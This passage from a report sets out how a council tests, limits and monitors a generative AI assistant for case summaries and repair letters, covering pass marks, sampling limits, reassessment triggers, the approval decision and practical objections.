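The assistant does better overall but fails on the critical facts. The difference between one and four could be due to chance, and the head of children's services might reasonably ask for a larger test. But the council set the pass mark in advance and has no evidence that the assistant is as safe as its staff on the critical facts, so it keeps this use switched off.

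The repair letters need a simpler comparison. The council checks 400 old letters and finds a factual error in 12 of them, or 3%. It uses this figure to set the limits for the rollout:

| Stage | Staff and uses | Check | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Testers with invented files | Try to reach personnel files from a housing account | No file reached |
| First six weeks | 50 planning and communications staff, with no file search | Compare 100 finished documents with the register | At most 5 outside the permitted uses |
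| Next three months | 100 housing staff writing repair letters | Compare 100 random letters a month with the records | At most 6 wrong in any month and 15 in total |
| After that | Other teams, once each has its own entry | A monthly sample for each entry | Limits set from each team's earlier work |

The monthly limit is higher than 3% because small samples vary by chance. The limit on the three-month total makes a lasting rise in errors easier to detect.

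In the second month of repair letters, the head of repairs asks to connect the database of home adaptations, such as ramps and stair lifts. A new data source is on the council's list of events that require reassessment, so the connection has to wait. The council reopens the entry for repair letters and the part of the product layer that covers access, but not the model layer. It first plans to exclude the database's notes on tenants' disabilities, but the data protection officer points out that an appointment to fit a stair lift reveals a disability even without the notes. The council sends only a few dozen letters about adaptations a month, so it keeps using its old standard letter for them and doesn't connect the database.

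The final decision came before launch, after a neighbouring council's data protection officer had reviewed the test. A director who had not bought the assistant signed it:

- **Documents with hardly any personal data, and repair letters:** conditionally approved. Before the launch, the council had to correct the file permissions, switch off the two features, train the staff and answer the reviewer's comments.
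- **Case summaries:** rejected until a new test meets the pass mark.
- **Ranking applicants:** rejected.

The approval lasts 12 months. It ends earlier if a sample exceeds its limit, if the assistant shows someone a file they are not allowed to open, or if the supplier replaces the model and the council cannot repeat its tests. The council rated the remaining risk of the approved uses as medium, so it did not have to consult the regulator. It published the assessment, the test results and the reviewer's comments, but not the details of its security settings.

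### Objections

No organisation seems to have tried all eight elements together, and the most obvious reason is the staff time they require. If the case-note test takes two hours per case to mark the facts, two to write a summary by hand and one to check the assistant's summary, 100 cases take 500 hours. That is about 14 weeks of a social worker's time, which children's services can rarely spare. A council that found the time would get a clear answer, but a town council with 30 staff could not run the test at all.

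Small bodies can share the model and product layers, and a group of councils could divide the test cases between them. They can also limit the assistant to documents with hardly any personal data, for which the register might fill only a page. This protects residents, but small councils would get the benefits of riskier uses later than large ones, or never. The Council of Europe's method includes a triage step to spare low-risk systems the full process, but this does not reduce the work of testing riskier uses.

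Staff may object that logs turn a privacy safeguard into surveillance. The design reduces this problem by sampling finished letters, which the council keeps anyway, instead of reading what employees type. Checking 100 letters a month takes about eight hours at five minutes each. The council can also keep the results away from line managers and agree the rules with staff representatives. But some forbidden uses, such as asking the assistant to guess why a colleague is off sick, may leave no finished document. The council can look for these only by searching prompts, and it would have to decide how much searching is proportionate. If it searches too much, staff may move to chatbots on their own phones, which it cannot monitor.

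Permitted uses may also drift. An officer who uses the assistant to confirm repairs may start to explain delays, then answer complaints, and finally draft refusals, without any step seeming large. Vestland assumed that people will do whatever the technology allows. The register makes drift easier to recognise, and the expiry date forces someone to look at each entry again, but neither catches drift early. If 1% of repair letters had turned into refusals, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that a monthly sample of 100 contained none of them. Blocking the assistant's access to the folders that staff need for refusals would be more reliable, at least where the files are separate, although an officer could still paste in the text.

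Finally, a test result applies to only one version of a changing product. If the council has good reason to store its marked cases beyond the first test, it can run them again when the supplier announces a new model. The repeat takes about 100 hours instead of 500, because the facts and the handwritten summaries already exist, and a better model could pass where the old one failed. However, a supplier that updates the model for all its customers at once may leave no time for this. The council would then have to switch the assistant off until it has finished the tests, as NTNU did with Copilot Chat. That is fairly easy in the first month but would be much harder after two years, when new staff have never written a repair letter without the assistant.
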